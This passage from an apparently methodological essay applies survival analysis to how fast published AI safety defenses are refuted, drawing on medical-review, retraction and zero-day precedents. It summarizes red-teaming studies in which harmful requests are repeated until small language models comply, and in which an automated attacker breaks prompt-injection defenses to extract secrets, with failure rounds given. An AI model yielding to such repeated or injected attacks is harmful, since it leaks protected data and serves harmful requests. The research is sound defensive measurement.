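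Wadhwa, Rasendran and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine*, used a five-year window to study 445 retracted cardiology articles. The trend towards faster retraction remained (p = 0.04), as it did when they removed the author with the most retractions, who had contributed to 43 of the articles. This is better evidence of a real change than the difference between 49.82 and 23.82 months. However, the study covers only retracted articles, so it can't show whether journals now retract a larger share of flawed work.

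Using an equal window also doesn't identify the cause of a trend. If more people were testing defenses in 2024 than in 2021, the share of claims refuted within 12 months could rise even if the quality of the claims hadn't changed.

### Precedents in medicine and software

The closest precedent for a cohort of safety claims comes from medicine. A systematic review combines the results of all the studies its authors can find on a question, and new studies can make it out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005.

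They set their criteria for calling a review outdated before measuring anything. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in effect size, for a main outcome or for deaths. Qualitative signals included new information about harm and substantially different descriptions of a treatment's effectiveness in later research. These rules serve the same purpose as the 20% and 80% limits for partial and full refutations.

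The team found a signal for 57 of the 100 reviews. The median time without a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). Signals appeared for cardiovascular reviews at 2.7 times the rate for other reviews (hazard ratio 2.70). An analyst of safety claims could compare defenses with and without public code in the same way.

The start date made a large difference here too. Within a year of publication, 15% of the reviews had a signal, including 7% that had one on the day they appeared. Only 4% had a signal within a year of the end of their search for studies. Much of that year had usually passed before the review was published, so the decline looks faster when counted from publication than from the search.

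Shojania and colleagues looked for new evidence on every review in their sample, whether or not anyone had challenged it. A team studying safety claims can search for refutations just as thoroughly, but will find none for a claim that nobody has tested. The medical results aren't entirely free of attention bias either, because they depended on other researchers running new trials. Shojania's team also judged whether reviews needed updating without experts in each medical topic. And an outdated review may have been right when it appeared, whereas a refuted safety claim was wrong, or much too strong, from the start.

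Retraction studies are less useful as a model because they usually start from a list of retracted papers. Steen's team also measured the delay from an article's print publication, which understates it whenever the online version came first.

They found that retractions for misconduct came sooner in journals with more citations per article, but citation rates explained only about 1% of the variation in delay. Attention may still matter a lot for safety claims, because the sample leaves out flawed articles that nobody noticed, and attention may have its largest effect on whether a flaw is noticed at all.

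Security researchers have used Kaplan–Meier on software flaws. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied 207 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the public doesn't yet know about) and the programs that exploit them. A private research group had collected them over 14 years. Ablon explains that she could not leave out the flaws that were still secret when calculating typical lifetimes, because nobody knew how long those would last.

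A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter remained secret for more than 9.53 years. The average of 6.9 years is less certain because it comes from fitting an exponential curve, which assumes that the risk of discovery is constant. That curve would have a quarter of the flaws becoming public within about two years, so it underestimates early discoveries. The average also depends on the longest lifetimes, which nobody has finished observing.

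The Intercept (2017) reported that no pattern distinguished long-lived exploits from short-lived ones, and that severe flaws were no more likely than others to be fixed quickly. Ablon is more cautious in her slides, writing that she found no statistically significant differences for most characteristics, probably because the data were limited. A study of a few dozen safety claims would be even less able to rule out such differences.

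Ablon also calculated how often other people found and published a flaw that the group was keeping secret. The rate was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a year and 40% over all 14 years. A statement that "40% of claims are refuted" would likewise be hard to interpret unless it gave the period over which refutations were counted.

Besides secret and public flaws, her categories include "immortal" flaws and flaws that disappear when developers rewrite the code for other reasons. Someone studying safety claims needs similar categories for claims that rest on a proof and for methods that designers abandon.

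Two newer studies count from different starting points. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses Kaplan–Meier to study how long publicly disclosed flaws remain unresolved in software projects. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* measures from the date a developer introduced the flaw, which a tool identifies from the code's history. According to the paper, these dates are approximate, so the absolute lifetimes are too. The Linux study's starting point is closer to the one for a safety claim, because a flawed method has its flaw from the day it is published.

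### Counting attempts or computing time

Some researchers apply survival analysis to attacks, counting the attempts, rounds or seconds of computing until a system fails. These studies measure effort only once an attack has started, so they leave out the wait for a skilled attacker, which made up most of the honeypots defense's 516-day lag.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small language models, repeating each request unchanged until the model complied or ten attempts had failed.

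| Model | Requests that succeeded | $S(10)$ | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 of 60 | 90% | 2 tries |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 48% | 2 tries |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 4 of 60 | 93% | 6 tries |

The reported medians can't be Kaplan–Meier medians. For Llama, 90% of the requests had not succeeded after ten tries, so the median is more than ten. The reported median of 2 appears to cover only the six requests that succeeded, which is the same mistake as reporting 3 months for the ten invented claims. For Phi-3 Mini, $S(t)$ was 57% after five tries and 48% after ten, so the median is between six and ten tries.

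The survival curves themselves are more useful, but they depend on another language model to decide whether each request succeeded. In a separate check, that model disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of cases and gave an inconclusive result in another 6.4%. Some of the recorded successes may therefore be false.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a language model protected by one of seven defenses. It made ten attacks per round and stopped after a near-complete leak or 500 rounds. Five defenses failed, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277, and two held throughout. The median for the five failures is 84 rounds, while the Kaplan–Meier median for all seven defenses is 247. A test that ended after 25 rounds would have found no failures.

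The two defenses that held both included the same filter, which checks the model's output before the user sees it. If an analyst treats them as dependent and counts them as one result, the median for the remaining six results falls from 247 rounds to 84. With so few defenses, the median depends heavily on this choice.

Deep and colleagues write that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. But when they removed the filter from a defense that combined several methods, it leaked only fragments in 5,000 attacks and never came close to the level that had counted as a failure, so by that standard it had not broken. Most of the team works for Swept AI, and the paper recommends the company's testing tool, which is another reason for an independent replication.

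Computing time can also mislead, because a defender could extend a classifier's survival time simply by making it slower. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, define survival time as the time until an attack makes a classifier give a wrong answer. They argue that a model is clearly broken if improving it costs more than finding an input that fools it. Deeper networks lasted slightly longer in their experiments, but mainly because they took longer to process each image.

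Nobody can convert attempts or computing time into days of public lag, so coders should record each in a separate field, along with the limit at which the tester gave up.

### The dated pairs by area

The table summarizes the pairs of claims and refutations from the earlier sections whose lag has both a lower and an upper limit. It uses one lag for each original claim and leaves out revised methods, prize challenges, and pairs whose verdict is provisional, disputed or borderline, or rests on results outside the claim. The dates are based on the assumption that the first version of each paper already contained the relevant claim or result. Ranges show the lowest and highest values that the uncertain dates allow.

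| Area | Pairs | Refuting studies | Shortest lag in days | Median lag in days | Longest lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 20 | 8 | 1 to 60 | 97 to 108 | 580 to 638 |
| Machine unlearning | 3 | 3 | 93 to 151 | 154 to 213 | 213 to 272 |
| Concept erasure | 5 | 2 | 32 to 161 | 123 to 242 | 943 to 1,003 |
| Watermarking | 2 | 2 | 52 to 310 | 210 to 368 | 367 to 426 |

These figures describe 30 documented refutations and are not estimates for all published claims, because the table leaves out claims that held or that nobody tested.

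The robustness median also depends heavily on one batch. Seven of the 20 lags come from the ICLR 2018 re-test, and all seven are 97 days. Counting that batch as a single lag raises the median to between 109 and 197 days. The table leaves out 23 broken defenses from the 2020 and 2025 batches because their lags have no upper limit. With them included, the median would still be at least 97 days but would have no upper limit, because more than half of the lags would have none.

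Differences between the areas are no more reliable. The unlearning row has three pairs, and its newest claim dates from October 2024, so that claim's lag could not have been much more than two years by October 2026. The longest lag in concept erasure belongs to a claim from 2016, which has had ten years to be refuted. A fair comparison would follow a cohort of claims from each area for the same length of time and include the unrefuted claims.
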